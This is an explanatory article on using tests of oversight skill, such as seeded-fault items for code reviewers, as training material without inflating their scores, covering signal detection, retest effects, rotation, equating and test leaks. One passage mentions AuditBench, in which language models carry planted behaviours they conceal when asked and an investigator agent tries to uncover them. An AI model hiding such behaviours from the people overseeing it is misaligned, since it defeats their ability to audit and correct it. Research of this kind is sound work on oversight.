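# Using tests of oversight skill for training while keeping them valid as measurements

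## What oversight tests are and why they become training material

An oversight test is a set of cases with known answers, used to score how well an overseer finds faults. The overseer is a person or AI system whose job is to find faults in the work of an AI system or of others, such as a senior radiologist who rechecks a diagnostic program's readings or a programmer who reviews an AI agent's code before it goes into a product. Many rules for the use of AI rely on human checks. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk systems, and a test with known answers is one of the few ways to find out whether those people can. The same cases also make good practice material, but practicing on a test changes what its score means.

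### The overseer's task and how a test scores it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The overseer monitors what the system does and intervenes when something is wrong. The paper treats monitoring as signal detection, which means telling a meaningful signal from background noise. The overseer collects cues until there is enough evidence to act, but may never receive the relevant cue, or may overlook or misread it. Intervening also requires things that a test of fault-finding mostly doesn't measure, such as the authority to halt the system. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a survey by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers oversight before an AI system's release (audits), during its use (monitoring) and after an incident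 (investigation).

Each case in an oversight test is called an item. The test builder deliberately puts a fault, called a seeded fault, into some items so that the right answer is certain. The other items are sound. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the overseer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the overseer flags.

A score needs both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. In a test of 100 reports, 20 of them with a seeded fault, a reviewer who flags all 100 has a perfect hit rate, but also a false alarm rate of 100%, so the flags don't show which reports are faulty. A reviewer who flags 15 of the faulty reports and 8 of the 80 sound ones is far more useful, with a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

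Some programmers behaved much like the first reviewer in an experiment by Kaufman and Murali (2026), *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed 86 Python programmers assertions, lines of code that state what a function's output must satisfy, and asked whether each was correct. A language model had written the assertions, some right and some wrong. On a function called match_parens, the programmers rejected most assertions, whether right or wrong. Of those who saw the wrong assertion, 82.4% flagged it, which would look like excellent oversight on its own, but only 18.2% of those who saw the right assertion accepted it. On another function, any_int, a smaller share flagged the wrong assertion, but the programmers' judgment was much better.

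Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. A d′ of zero means the overseer cannot tell faulty items from sound ones. The table applies the formula to the pooled rates from Kaufman and Murali and from *EduPanel* (2026), a study in which experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos that contained planted errors.

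| Items | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| match_parens (Kaufman and Murali) | 82.4% | 81.8% | 0.02 |
| any_int (Kaufman and Murali) | 75.0% | 17.6% | 1.6 |
| All assertions (Kaufman and Murali) | 49.0% | 26.1% | 0.6 |
| Planted rating errors (*EduPanel*) | 44% | 10% | 1.1 |

The figures for single functions are rough, since each percentage is based on only about 14 judgments on average. Still, the rankings by hit rate and by d′ differ from the first row on. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing their own test of AI-assisted work, warn that a test that counts only hits "rewards suspicion", and that the right amount of suspicion depends on how common faults are and how serious each kind of mistake is. An overseer who flags freely may therefore do well on a test where half the items are faulty but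 badly in a job where one case in a thousand is.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between test takers rather than chance. Longer tests are more reliable. If a test has reliability ρ, one with k times as many comparable items has reliability kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), so a five-item test with a reliability of 0.5 would reach 0.8 at twenty items. Tests that use realistic tasks need many items because a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they happen to get, a long-standing finding that Peh and colleagues point to.

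Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the skill the test is meant to measure, which here is finding real faults in real work. A test can be reliable without being valid. If the program that inserts the seeded faults always leaves a double space behind, an overseer who has noticed this can score near the top every time just by looking for double spaces. Peh and colleagues explain that validity also belongs to a particular use of a score, not to the test itself. Items that give a valid score for a newcomer can give a misleading one for somebody who has practised on them for a month.

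### A test of people overseeing a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested 36 people who could program in Python. In each of six short tasks, a coding agent wrote a function and the participant decided when the work was good enough to hand over. The tasks came in two rounds, each with one correct function, one with a blatant defect that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent, and they knew the checks covered only basic functions. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and recorded keystrokes, gaze and heart activity. After each task, they asked participants how confident they were in the result and how thoroughly they had checked it.

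The silent defects were small logic errors. In the Billing task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a member's total. In Conflicts, it merged back-to-back classes in the same room because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), including 9 of 12 on Billing but only 1 of 12 on Conflicts. Nothing in the pilot sessions had suggested so wide a gap. A test builder would have judged these participants fairly good overseers using faults like the one in Billing, but very poor ones using faults like the one in Conflicts.

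Participants' confidence did not indicate who had overseen well. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Kaufman and Murali likewise found that confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether the judgment was right or wrong.

Activity was not a much better guide to oversight. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the required one, but they often reran the supplied example or asked the agent to review its own code, and neither was likely to reveal the defect. To expose the defect in Billing, for example, a participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund and see that the balance was not zero. Participants produced evidence this revealing in 35 cases, but in five of those they did not understand what it meant. Gaze and heart activity were not reliable indicators either. Participants spent an average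 of 10.8 minutes on defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Without knowing where the defects were, an observer would have learned little about participants' oversight by watching them work or asking them how it had gone.

The study is less informative about individuals. Each participant faced two silent defects, and 16 of the 35 with a recorded outcome on both caught one and missed the other. If everyone had had the same 39% chance of catching each defect, about 17 would have done so. Participants probably did differ in skill, since advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the defects and beginners fixed 16.7%, but two defects per person are far too few to show who has the skill.

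Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had fared, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. The second round used new tasks, so participants could not have been remembering answers. They made extra checks about as often as before but aimed them better, and recognition of the defect rose from 30.6% to 54.3%. This may be real learning, but participants had also discovered that the tasks contained planted faults, and one began to suspect "a trap in the questions". This alertness may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the contrast is suggestive at best. More suspicion would raise the hit rate just as more skill would, and distinguishing the two would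 require the false alarm rate on correct code.

Participants in that study could in principle have understood everything the agent wrote. Earlier research had looked for ways to study overseers who know less than the system they oversee. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) explored "sandwiching", a design Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. The model knows more than a group of non-experts but less than a group of experts. The non-experts must get reliable answers out of the model, and the experts only judge the result at the end. In a first small experiment, with a standard answer key in place of the experts, non-experts chatted with an unreliable assistant to answer exam questions and timed questions about long stories. They scored about 10 percentage points above the assistant alone and up to 36 points above their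 own unaided results. The design bars non-experts from getting any help from the experts, which keeps the grading out of the non-experts' training. But researchers may revise their method after each expert verdict and try again, so the experts' answers still shape later attempts.

The overseer under test can also be an AI system. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it does not reveal when asked directly. They then had an investigator agent try to uncover the behaviours.

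### Why trainers want the same cases

Ordinary work is a poor way to learn oversight, because serious faults are rare in most jobs and an overseer who misses one seldom finds out at the time. The programmers who passed silent defects with high confidence would have had no reason to change their habits if the researchers had not shown them the results. Gaube and colleagues count feedback on past outcomes among the things that help an overseer interpret cues correctly. Trainers can provide this feedback by seeding faults, since they control how often the faults appear and can give the overseer the answer within minutes.

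Good items also take a lot of work to make. Kaufman and Murali started from a collection that covered 164 functions. Only 29 had both a right and a wrong assertion fit for use, and the researchers then dropped three of those as ambiguous. Peh and colleagues write each item from scratch, trace every point in its answer key to a line in the materials, and have a person take it. They then run an AI model on the task alone five times, to see whether a candidate could pass by copying. When they instructed the model to state a falsehood for candidates to catch, it refused, so they now insert the errors by code. Every item in a reliable test needs this kind of work, so an organisation that has made a few hundred will be reluctant to use each one only once.

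Another worry is that people lose skills when AI does the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that it applies fully to people who supervise AI agents. There is stronger evidence that people fail to acquire skills when they use AI than that they lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a later quiz without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reported that the gap was widest on debugging, the part of the quiz closest to oversight. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people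 who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was gone, and that their assisted scores overstated what they could do alone. Participants chose when to ask for help, so the difference may partly reflect which people asked.

Two studies of colonoscopy disagree about whether using AI erodes established skill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes Polish research on 19 experienced doctors, whose detection of precancerous growths in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced an AI detector. The research compared the three months before with the three months after, without randomisation, and a change in the mix of patients could account for some of the drop. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through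 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of such a detector, and found no loss of skill after it was removed. Their trial was better designed, because it was prospective and compared each doctor with their own earlier record, though several of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the final phase. The loss of established skill is therefore plausible but far from settled. The risk has still prompted calls for regular practice without AI, as in the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*.

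Testing can become training without anyone planning it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them, and responding to misses with a break, a change of duties or retraining. This is a covert test, a test case placed in normal work without the overseer's knowledge, and it also trains the overseer once someone reveals the error. Airports have long done something similar, projecting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags both to train screeners and to score them. Mitchell and colleagues caution that measures of overseers' behaviour are subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim at it. A higher score after training on such cases may therefore not show more skill at finding real faults.

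## What a higher score means after practice on the test

An overseer who scores higher after practising on an oversight test may have become better at finding faults, memorised the answers, or learned how this particular test works. Usually all three contribute. A trainer can estimate how much each contributed by giving the overseer three sets of items, each less similar to the practice material than the last.

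### Splitting a score gain into three parts

Item memory helps only with cases the overseer has already seen. Someone who remembers that the billing function ignores refunds will flag it next time without reading the code. Familiarity helps with every item from the same source. It includes knowing the format, such as how long to spend on each case. It also includes knowing the regularities of the item generator (the people, procedure or program that produces the items), such as the double space that gives away a seeded fault. Transferable skill still helps with cases from other sources.

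The practice pool holds the items the overseer trained on with feedback. The sealed pool comes from the same generator, but nobody has trained on it. The transfer set comes from a different generator or consists of real past cases.

Suppose an overseer scores 60% on all three sets before training. Half the items in each set are faulty and the rest are sound. The score is the share of all items the overseer judges correctly, so flagging more freely does little to raise it.

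| Item set | Before | After | Gain in points | What can produce the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice pool | 60% | 85% | 25 | Item memory, familiarity, skill |
| Sealed pool | 60% | 75% | 15 | Familiarity, skill |
| Transfer set | 60% | 68% | 8 | Skill |

Item memory accounts for the difference between the practice pool and the sealed pool, 85 − 75 = 10 points. Familiarity accounts for 75 − 68 = 7 points, and transferable skill for 68 − 60 = 8. Score inflation is the amount by which a test score rises more than the skill the test is meant to measure. The score on the practised items rose by 25 points and the skill by 8, so 17 points are inflation.

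The 7 points for familiarity are the hardest to interpret. They could come from spotting double spaces, which is useless in real work, or from learning to look for faults that this generator often produces, such as "less than or equal to" in place of "less than", which is useful wherever programmers make the same mistake. The 8 points for skill can also be too high. If every case in the transfer set contains at most one fault, as in the practice pool, an overseer who stops looking after finding one will score well on both but miss faults in real work that contains several. A transfer set therefore has to differ from the practice pool in the same ways that real work does.

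The split also depends on the scale. If the overseer errs equally often on faulty and sound items, the score before training corresponds to a d′ of 0.51. The scores after training correspond to 0.94 on the transfer set, 1.35 on the sealed pool and 2.07 on the practice pool. Measured in d′, item memory makes up 46% of the gain instead of 40%, and skill makes up 27% instead of 32%.

Chance is a bigger problem, because with 100 items in each set, the 7-point difference between the sealed pool and the transfer set has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. Reducing the margin to 4 points requires about 1,000 judgments per set, which a trainer can usually collect only by pooling results from many overseers. The method is therefore better for judging a training programme than for judging a single person.

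### Equal difficulty and an untrained control group

The subtraction works only if the three sets were equally hard at the start. Suppose the faults in the transfer set were subtler, so that the overseer would have scored only 55% on it before training. A final score of 68% would then mean a 13-point gain in transferable skill, and familiarity would account for only 2 of the 15 points gained on the sealed pool.

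Test builders can check this by giving the sets to randomly assigned groups of untrained people and adjusting for any difference in their scores. The overseer's scores before training have to come from other items of the same difficulty, because attempting an item is itself practice on it. Wing's *Practice Effects with Traditional Mental Test Items* analysed a US government job test for college graduates and found that scores rose slightly but consistently from the first form of the test to the second. Such a rise could come from practice or from slightly easier items in the second form.

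Even with well-matched sets, the overseer might have improved without the training, because the first test and a month of ordinary work are both practice. *Computer-Based Training and Repeated Test Performance*, by Hermes, Maier and colleagues, cites a 2011 experiment by Freund and Holling in which students took a test of figure puzzles twice. Students who trained online every day between the tests gained 0.97 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average), while those who did not train gained 0.49. Without the untrained group for comparison, the training would have looked about twice as effective as it was.

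If an untrained control group in the worked example went from 60% to 63% on the transfer set over the same month, the training would account for only 5 of the 8 points. The programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more silent defects after seeing their first results, but all of them saw those results, so it is unclear how much a second round alone would have helped.

### What happens when people retake a test

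Psychologists call the rise in scores from one attempt to the next a retest effect. *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests* (Scharfen, Jansen and Holling, 2018) sorts the proposed causes into real gains in ability, a reduction in distractions such as anxiety or an unfamiliar format, and knowledge specific to the test, including remembered items. A second score can therefore be more valid than the first if confusion about the format lowered the first.

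The best-known estimate comes from *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007), which combined 50 studies of cognitive ability tests with 134,436 participants. The average gain from retaking a test was 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The gain was larger when people retook an identical form of the test than when they took an alternate form (different items of the same kind), and larger again when they had coaching. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) reports that average effects in several meta-analyses were 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations for identical forms and 0.22 to 0.23 for alternate forms.

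More than half of the gain therefore remains when the items change. The remaining gain isn't necessarily skill, because an alternate form normally follows the same plan as the original, so familiarity helps on it too. New items may not even remove the effect of remembering the old ones. Sommer and Arendasy report that when new items differ only on the surface, gains are often almost as large as on identical items. An example is a billing function with new names and amounts that again leaves out the refunds. If a sealed pool were full of such near-copies, remembered answers would look like skill.

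The mix also varies with the task. *Practice-Oriented Retest Learning as the Basic Form of Cognitive Plasticity* (Yang, 2011) describes research by Salthouse and Tucker-Drob in which alternate forms greatly reduced retest effects on most tests of memory and reasoning, but hardly at all on tests of spatial visualisation and perceptual speed. In an experiment by Yang, 31 older adults took tests of reasoning, speed and attention in eight sessions, with entirely new items each time. Over the sessions they gave more correct answers in all three areas, but the share of their answers that was correct rose steadily only in reasoning. In speed and attention, they mostly answered more items. On an oversight test with a time limit, overseers could likewise find more faults by working faster, without judging each case any better.

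These gains rarely carry over to different kinds of task. Sommer and Arendasy conclude that people who retake or prepare for a test refine their strategies for a particular kind of item but don't improve the broader abilities the test is meant to measure. In one experiment that Yang reviews, 72 older adults received tutoring on figure puzzles, practised the puzzles on their own, or did neither. Tutoring and solitary practice improved performance on other tasks equally, but almost only on similar puzzles. In a much larger online study, six weeks of practice improved people's performance on the trained tasks but not on other tasks that measured the same abilities.

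This evidence comes mainly from tests of reasoning, memory and speed, which are meant to measure abilities that people can't easily study for. Finding faults depends much more on knowledge, such as how refunds ought to work. Hermes and colleagues argue that retesting does not raise real ability, but they make an exception for knowledge. The share of a score gain that transfers may therefore be larger for overseers than for people who solve figure puzzles.

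### Learning from being tested

Research on retrieval practice strengthens the case that a higher score can reflect real improvement. Retrieval practice means recalling information from memory instead of rereading it. In the standard experiment, everyone studies some material, and then one group studies it again while another spends the same time answering questions about it. The group that answered questions usually remembers more on a later test. A 2014 meta-analysis by Rowland put the advantage at half a standard deviation overall. It was 0.69 standard deviations when the final test came more than a day later and 0.41 when it came sooner. Rereading produces higher scores when the final test follows practice immediately, so a trainer who measures progress at the end of a practice session may misjudge which method works better.

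The evidence that retrieval practice helps people handle new cases is less settled than the evidence that it helps them remember the material. Researchers have disagreed about whether it helps with complex problem-solving, though a 2021 meta-analysis by Chunliang Yang and colleagues found that it does. It also helps people learn to sort photographs of birds into families, a task fairly close to recognising types of fault. Some studies have found benefits for clinical skills, and the section on professional certification below describes a trial with practising family physicians.

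The experiments on retrieval practice don't contradict the evidence of inflation. They test whether people learn more from answering questions than from rereading, whereas inflation means that scores rise by more than people have learned. In the worked example, practice improved the overseer's work on unfamiliar cases by 8 points and may have been the best training available, but the score on the practised items rose three times as much.

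### High-stakes school tests and a second measure

Schools have the longest record of what happens when people train for a test that is also used to judge them. In the United States, each state gives its own tests to nearly all pupils in certain grades and uses the results to hold schools accountable. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests only a sample of pupils in each state, typically about 1,750 per grade and subject, and schools have much less reason to prepare for it. Comparing state test results with NAEP results is like comparing results on a practice pool and a transfer set, although the tests differ in content as well as stakes.

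The education researcher Daniel Koretz and colleagues made the comparison another way in a 1991 study of a large school district that had replaced its high-stakes test a few years earlier. Scores had dropped when the new test arrived, then climbed as teachers got used to it. The researchers gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who did clearly worse on it than earlier pupils had done when it still counted. Much of the apparent progress was therefore specific to the test in use.

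*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, calls the evidence thin and objects that others cannot check one of the main studies, from 1991, because it names neither the district nor the tests. The objection is fair to that study, but later research has found the same gap in many named states. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007) found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) estimates that from 2009 to 2024, state test scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores in each two-year period. From 2015 to 2024, excluding the pandemic years between 2019 and 2022, state scores rose by an average of 0.029 standard deviations every two years, while NAEP scores fell by 0.018.

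The cause of the gap is less certain than its existence. Teachers may drill pupils in the format of the state test, and some schools have cheated or kept weak pupils from taking it. But a state test follows the state's curriculum more closely than NAEP does, so some of the extra gain may be real learning of things NAEP doesn't cover. Reardon and colleagues say their figures fit both explanations, and they don't favor either. The 7 points for familiarity in the worked example are ambiguous in the same way.

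### Levels, rankings and trends

"The scores are inflated" can mean that people's scores are too high, that the wrong people score highest, or that scores are rising faster than skill. Any of these can happen without the others. An organisation that lets anyone who scores 80% or more approve an AI system's work needs the scores themselves to be accurate. It needs only an accurate ranking to pick its best overseers, and an accurate trend to tell whether oversight has improved since last year.

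If practice adds 10 points to everyone's score, some people who should fail will reach a fixed pass mark, but everyone's rank stays the same. Pallentin, Rummel and Danner found nearly this pattern in *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (2026). They tested 203 people three times, and the average score rose by about two thirds of a standard deviation, or 10 IQ points, from each test to the next. The rate of improvement did not differ significantly between people or depend on their initial ability. Sommer and Arendasy, however, report that more able people gain more, which would widen the gaps between people but mostly preserve their order.

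Rankings suffer when some people practise more than others. If practice gains have nothing to do with skill, the correlation between inflated scores and skill is

r = σ / √(σ² + g²),

where σ is the standard deviation of skill and g is the standard deviation of the practice gains. (The formula leaves out ordinary measurement error.) If everyone gains the same amount, g is zero and r is 1. If gains vary half as much as skill does, r is 0.89, and if they vary just as much, it is 0.71. The average gain does not appear in the formula at all. An organisation could subtract it from everyone's score and have the right average level with the wrong people at the top.

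Research on pilot selection in Germany suggests how much unequal practice matters. Hermes and colleagues cite an earlier study of 15,752 applicants in which the number of practice runs correlated at 0.39 with test performance, though keener applicants may both practise more and do better anyway. In their own study, 212 airline pilots who applied at least twice had free access to practice software before each attempt. Those who had practised more scored higher on the first attempt, but the amount of practice made no detectable difference on the second. The researchers think most of the pilots had by then learned what there was to learn about the tests, and they recommend giving every candidate practice before the first assessment. For the same reason, some AI researchers train every model on a benchmark's task before comparing the models, a method called train-before-test.

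A trend is misleading only while the inflation is changing. If last year's and this year's scores are both 10 points too high, the difference between them is still correct. If an unfamiliar format held everyone's first scores down and later scores are accurate, the current levels and rankings are right but the improvement is exaggerated. The first few rounds of a new test are therefore the least trustworthy. *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting* (Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr, 2002) followed 4,726 candidates for police jobs who took identical tests, and found that scores rose at both the second and the third attempt. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) combined 122 studies and found no further gains after the third attempt. A company that starts testing its overseers every quarter should expect rising scores for most of the first year even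 if nobody gets better at the job.

An inflated trend can still be informative. reardon and colleagues estimate that state test trends and NAEP trends have a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 after adjusting for measurement error, so states that improve more on their own tests also tend to improve more on NAEP. Because NAEP uses small samples, its estimate of a state's two-year trend has a typical error of 0.047 standard deviations. Using the raw state trend instead gives an error of 0.087. The researchers reduced the error to 0.027 by adjusting the state trend based on the past relationship between the two tests, then combining it with the NAEP result. They could make this adjustment only because NAEP had kept testing pupils in the same years.

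## Held-out items and rotation

An organisation without an outside test like NAEP can still get a fairly clean measurement from its own items if it uses each one for measurement before anyone trains on it. In a rotating pool, items stay sealed while they count towards scores, then move to the practice pool as new items replace them. If nothing leaks, rotation removes most of the gain from remembered answers, but overseers can still become familiar with the item generator.

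### The life of an item

Suppose a company tests its code reviewers every quarter on 50 items. Each item goes through six steps:

1. A writer produces the item, with or without a seeded fault, and records the correct answer and the reason for it.
2. A few dozen people try it out, ideally as an unmarked and unscored extra in a live test, so that they take it as seriously as the rest.
3. The test builder works out from their answers how hard the item is, and drops it if it turns out to be ambiguous.
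4. The item counts in one or more sealed tests. Reviewers see their total score but not which items they got wrong.
5. After a fixed number of uses, the builder moves the item to the practice pool, where reviewers get the answer and an explanation.
6. A new item that has already passed its tryout takes the empty place.

An item can move from measurement to practice but never back. Even total scores reveal a little about held-out items, so some AI benchmarks add noise to the scores or limit how often anyone can request them.

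If each item counts in two tests, the company needs 100 new items a year, plus extras to replace those that fail the tryout. Tryouts also make items less secret. With 25 people, an item's measured hit rate can have a standard error of 10 points, so a precise figure requires showing the item to many more people before it first counts in a test. People may also respond to the item differently once scores have consequences. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2025) builds on work by Koretz and Hamilton, who showed that validity evidence from low-stakes testing is not enough to justify using a test for accountability.

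### Anchor items and equating

New items make scores harder to compare. Kolen (2025), in *Linking and Equating I CTT Methods*, describes a 40-item test whose average score rises from 27 one year to 30 in another, with a different form each time. The later group may have been more able or its form may have been easier, and the averages alone don't show which. Equating is a statistical adjustment that makes scores on different forms interchangeable. It often relies on anchors, items that appear in both forms.

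Suppose 10 of the 40 items were anchors and the first group averaged 6.75 correct answers on them. If the later group also averaged 6.75, the two groups were equally able and the new form was 3 points easier, so the test builder subtracts 3 points from each new score. If it averaged 7.5, it improved by the same proportion on the identical items as on the whole test, so all 3 points reflect ability. An average of 7 would mean that 1 point came from ability and 2 from the easier form.

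A fuller method also matches the spread of scores. When equally able groups take forms X and Y, linear equating converts a score x on form X to

y = μ_Y + (σ_Y / σ_X)(x − μ_X),

where μ is the average score on a form and σ is the standard deviation. If form X has an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 5, and form Y has 27 and 6, then 35 on X is worth 33 on Y. With anchors, the builder first has to estimate what both averages would have been in a single group.

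Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, describes the ideal conversion as one that gives test takers at every level of ability no reason to prefer one form to the other. This requires both forms to measure the same thing, under the same conditions and with equally high reliability. *Linking and Equating II IRT Methods* (2025) stresses that the procedures are meant for minor differences in difficulty. They can't correct for a new form that tests a different skill.

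Equating is also unreliable when few people take the test, as is normal at a company with a few dozen overseers. One remedy is to borrow information from earlier equatings. Kim, Livingston and Lewis tried this in a 2011 study listed in *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026), from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). When 50 or fewer people took the new form, borrowing made the equating more accurate if the form was about as hard as its predecessor, but less accurate if it was much harder.

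A simpler solution dates from the First World War, when the builders of the Army Alpha, an intelligence test for American recruits, wanted several forms to prevent cheating. Moses recounts that they assigned items to forms at random, checked how hard each form was, and treated raw scores on the forms they kept as interchangeable. If hit rates on individual items have a standard deviation of 20 points, two random sets of 50 faulty items will typically differ by about 4 points in average hit rate. A small organisation may prefer that difference to the error from a poor equating.

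Another weakness of anchors is that they have to be old items, so they are the most likely to have leaked. Suppose that neither ability nor difficulty changed in the 40-item example, but a leak raised the average on the ten anchors from 6.75 to 7.5. The raw average would rise only from 27 to 27.75. But from the anchors, the test builder would conclude that the group was 3 points better and the new form 2.25 points harder, and would add 2.25 points to everyone's score, even for people who had never seen a leaked item. The reported average would be 30, although nobody had improved. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, warn that coaching can build inflation into a school test's scale in this way.

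### How fast a pool leaks

Some tests run on demand and draw each taker's items from a larger pool. If a session draws n items at random from a pool of N, a given item has a probability of 1 − n/N of staying out of that session and (1 − n/N)^k of staying out of k sessions. If takers remember and share everything they saw, the share of the pool they know after k sessions is

1 − (1 − n/N)^k.

The table shows the result for sessions of 50 items.

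| Pool size | 5 sessions | 10 sessions | 20 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 10% | 18% |

With a pool of 1,000 items, somebody who has heard from ten earlier takers about the items they saw can expect to know 20 of the 50 on their own test. If overseers catch 90% of the faults they have heard about and 75% of the others, knowing those 20 items raises the hit rate by 6 percentage points. Ten takers who each remember only half of what they saw still pass on 22% of the pool.

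Testing everyone at the same time avoids this problem, because no one can pass items on to later takers. A company that tests all its reviewers together on four dates a year, giving everyone the same 50 items and using new ones each time, uses 200 of the pool's 1,000 items a year.

Computer-adaptive tests leak faster than the formula suggests. The program chooses harder items after correct answers and easier ones after mistakes, and without a limit it tends to keep choosing the most informative items. Suppose half of each session comes from 100 favourite items and the other half from the remaining 900. After ten sessions, takers who share everything know 94% of the favourites and 25% of the rest. The items they know make up 59% of the next person's test, though only about 32% of the pool.

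Exposure control limits the share of takers who see any one item. When the best item reaches its limit, the program uses the next best, which makes the measurement somewhat less precise. The limit can't be lower than n/N, because every session still needs n items from the pool of N. In a pool of 1,000, the lowest possible limit is 5% of takers per item, which brings the leak back to 40% after ten sessions. Reducing it further requires a larger pool or fewer sessions.

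### The leak of the computerised GRE

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) introduced a computer-adaptive version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), the American graduate admissions test, in November 1993. The paper version was given on a few dates a year, with new questions each time, but the adaptive version was available almost every day. The federal judge Motz (1997) records in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd* that ETS used a single pool of questions until October 1994 and then switched to another. In May 1994, ETS had assured New York legislators that it used many pools at once.

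In the second half of 1994, the test-preparation company Kaplan sent 22 employees to take the test and report the questions they remembered. Eighteen of them took it after the switch, and from their reports Kaplan compiled about 200 questions then in use. Kaplan estimated that these made up 70% to 80% of the questions on the test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). If both figures are right, the pool held fewer than 300 questions. If the questions were drawn at random, each of the 18 would have needed to report only about 20 for Kaplan to collect 200.

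ETS suspended the test for the last week of December, cut the number of testing days for months afterwards and began rotating its question pools in January 1995. It also studied how much the questions overlapped between test takers, how easily people could memorise them and how much knowing them in advance helped.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the leak was. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995) quotes a claim, based on Kaplan's study, that someone who took the test twice in six months would know half the questions. An ETS representative replied that there was "no chance" of cheating by memorising earlier questions. But ETS's president later testified that one or two good memorisers could have given the next taker a substantial advantage, according to *ETS and Test Cheating* by FairTest, an advocacy group critical of standardised testing.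 FairTest also found that ETS test developers had warned of organised memorising a year before the launch, and that one had written that no amount of exposure control could rule it out.

Kaplan showed that the test's questions could leak, but not that scores had risen. ETS said it had no evidence of compromised results, and Motz thought a court could find that Kaplan wanted to discredit adaptive testing while it prepared its own course. Kaplan settled the case in January 1998 by paying $150,000 and promising not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again (Viadero 1998, *Education Week*).

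Rotation did not end the leaks. The Harvard Crimson's *GRE Revisions Scrapped* reports that some GRE questions appeared on websites in Asia around 2002. In response to the security concerns, ETS spent four years and $12 million on a revised test, then abandoned it because it could not provide enough seats. Leaks can also happen without a computerised test. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Ass'n of Am. Med. Colls. v. Mikaelian* describes a 1983 case in which the owner of a coaching company had taken the medical school admission test eight times, and the dispute concerned 879 questions in his practice material. Up to half the questions on that test appeared in more than one version.

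### Comparing old items with fresh ones

Test builders can look for a leak by comparing results on old and fresh items. Suppose a reviewer flags 90% of 50 faulty items that have been in use for a year and 75% of 50 new ones. The gap is 15 points, and its standard error is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 50 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 50) ≈ 0.075,

or 7.5 points. The 95% range for the gap runs from just above 0 to almost 30 points, so the result is barely informative about this reviewer. A company that ran the check on 200 honest reviewers would find about five with a gap this large by chance.

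Pooling the results of 25 reviewers would reduce the standard error to 1.5 points if reviewers were the only source of random error. But if they all take the same 100 items, the fresh set may happen to be harder than the old one. With the spread of item difficulty assumed above, this adds about 4 points of error however many reviewers there are. The builder can reduce this error by giving each reviewer a different random selection of items, or by having people who have seen neither set take both. A leak, unlike suspicion alone, should raise the hit rate and lower the false alarm rate on the old items only.

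In 1998, Koretz and Barron made a comparison of this kind in Kentucky, where the state's school test reused some items. They checked whether schools with larger score gains also had a larger gap between scores on reused and new items, according to Koretz and Béguin. They found no such relationship in reading and a modest one in three of four mathematics comparisons. The new items resembled the old ones, so preparation for the old ones may have raised scores on both and hidden part of the inflation.

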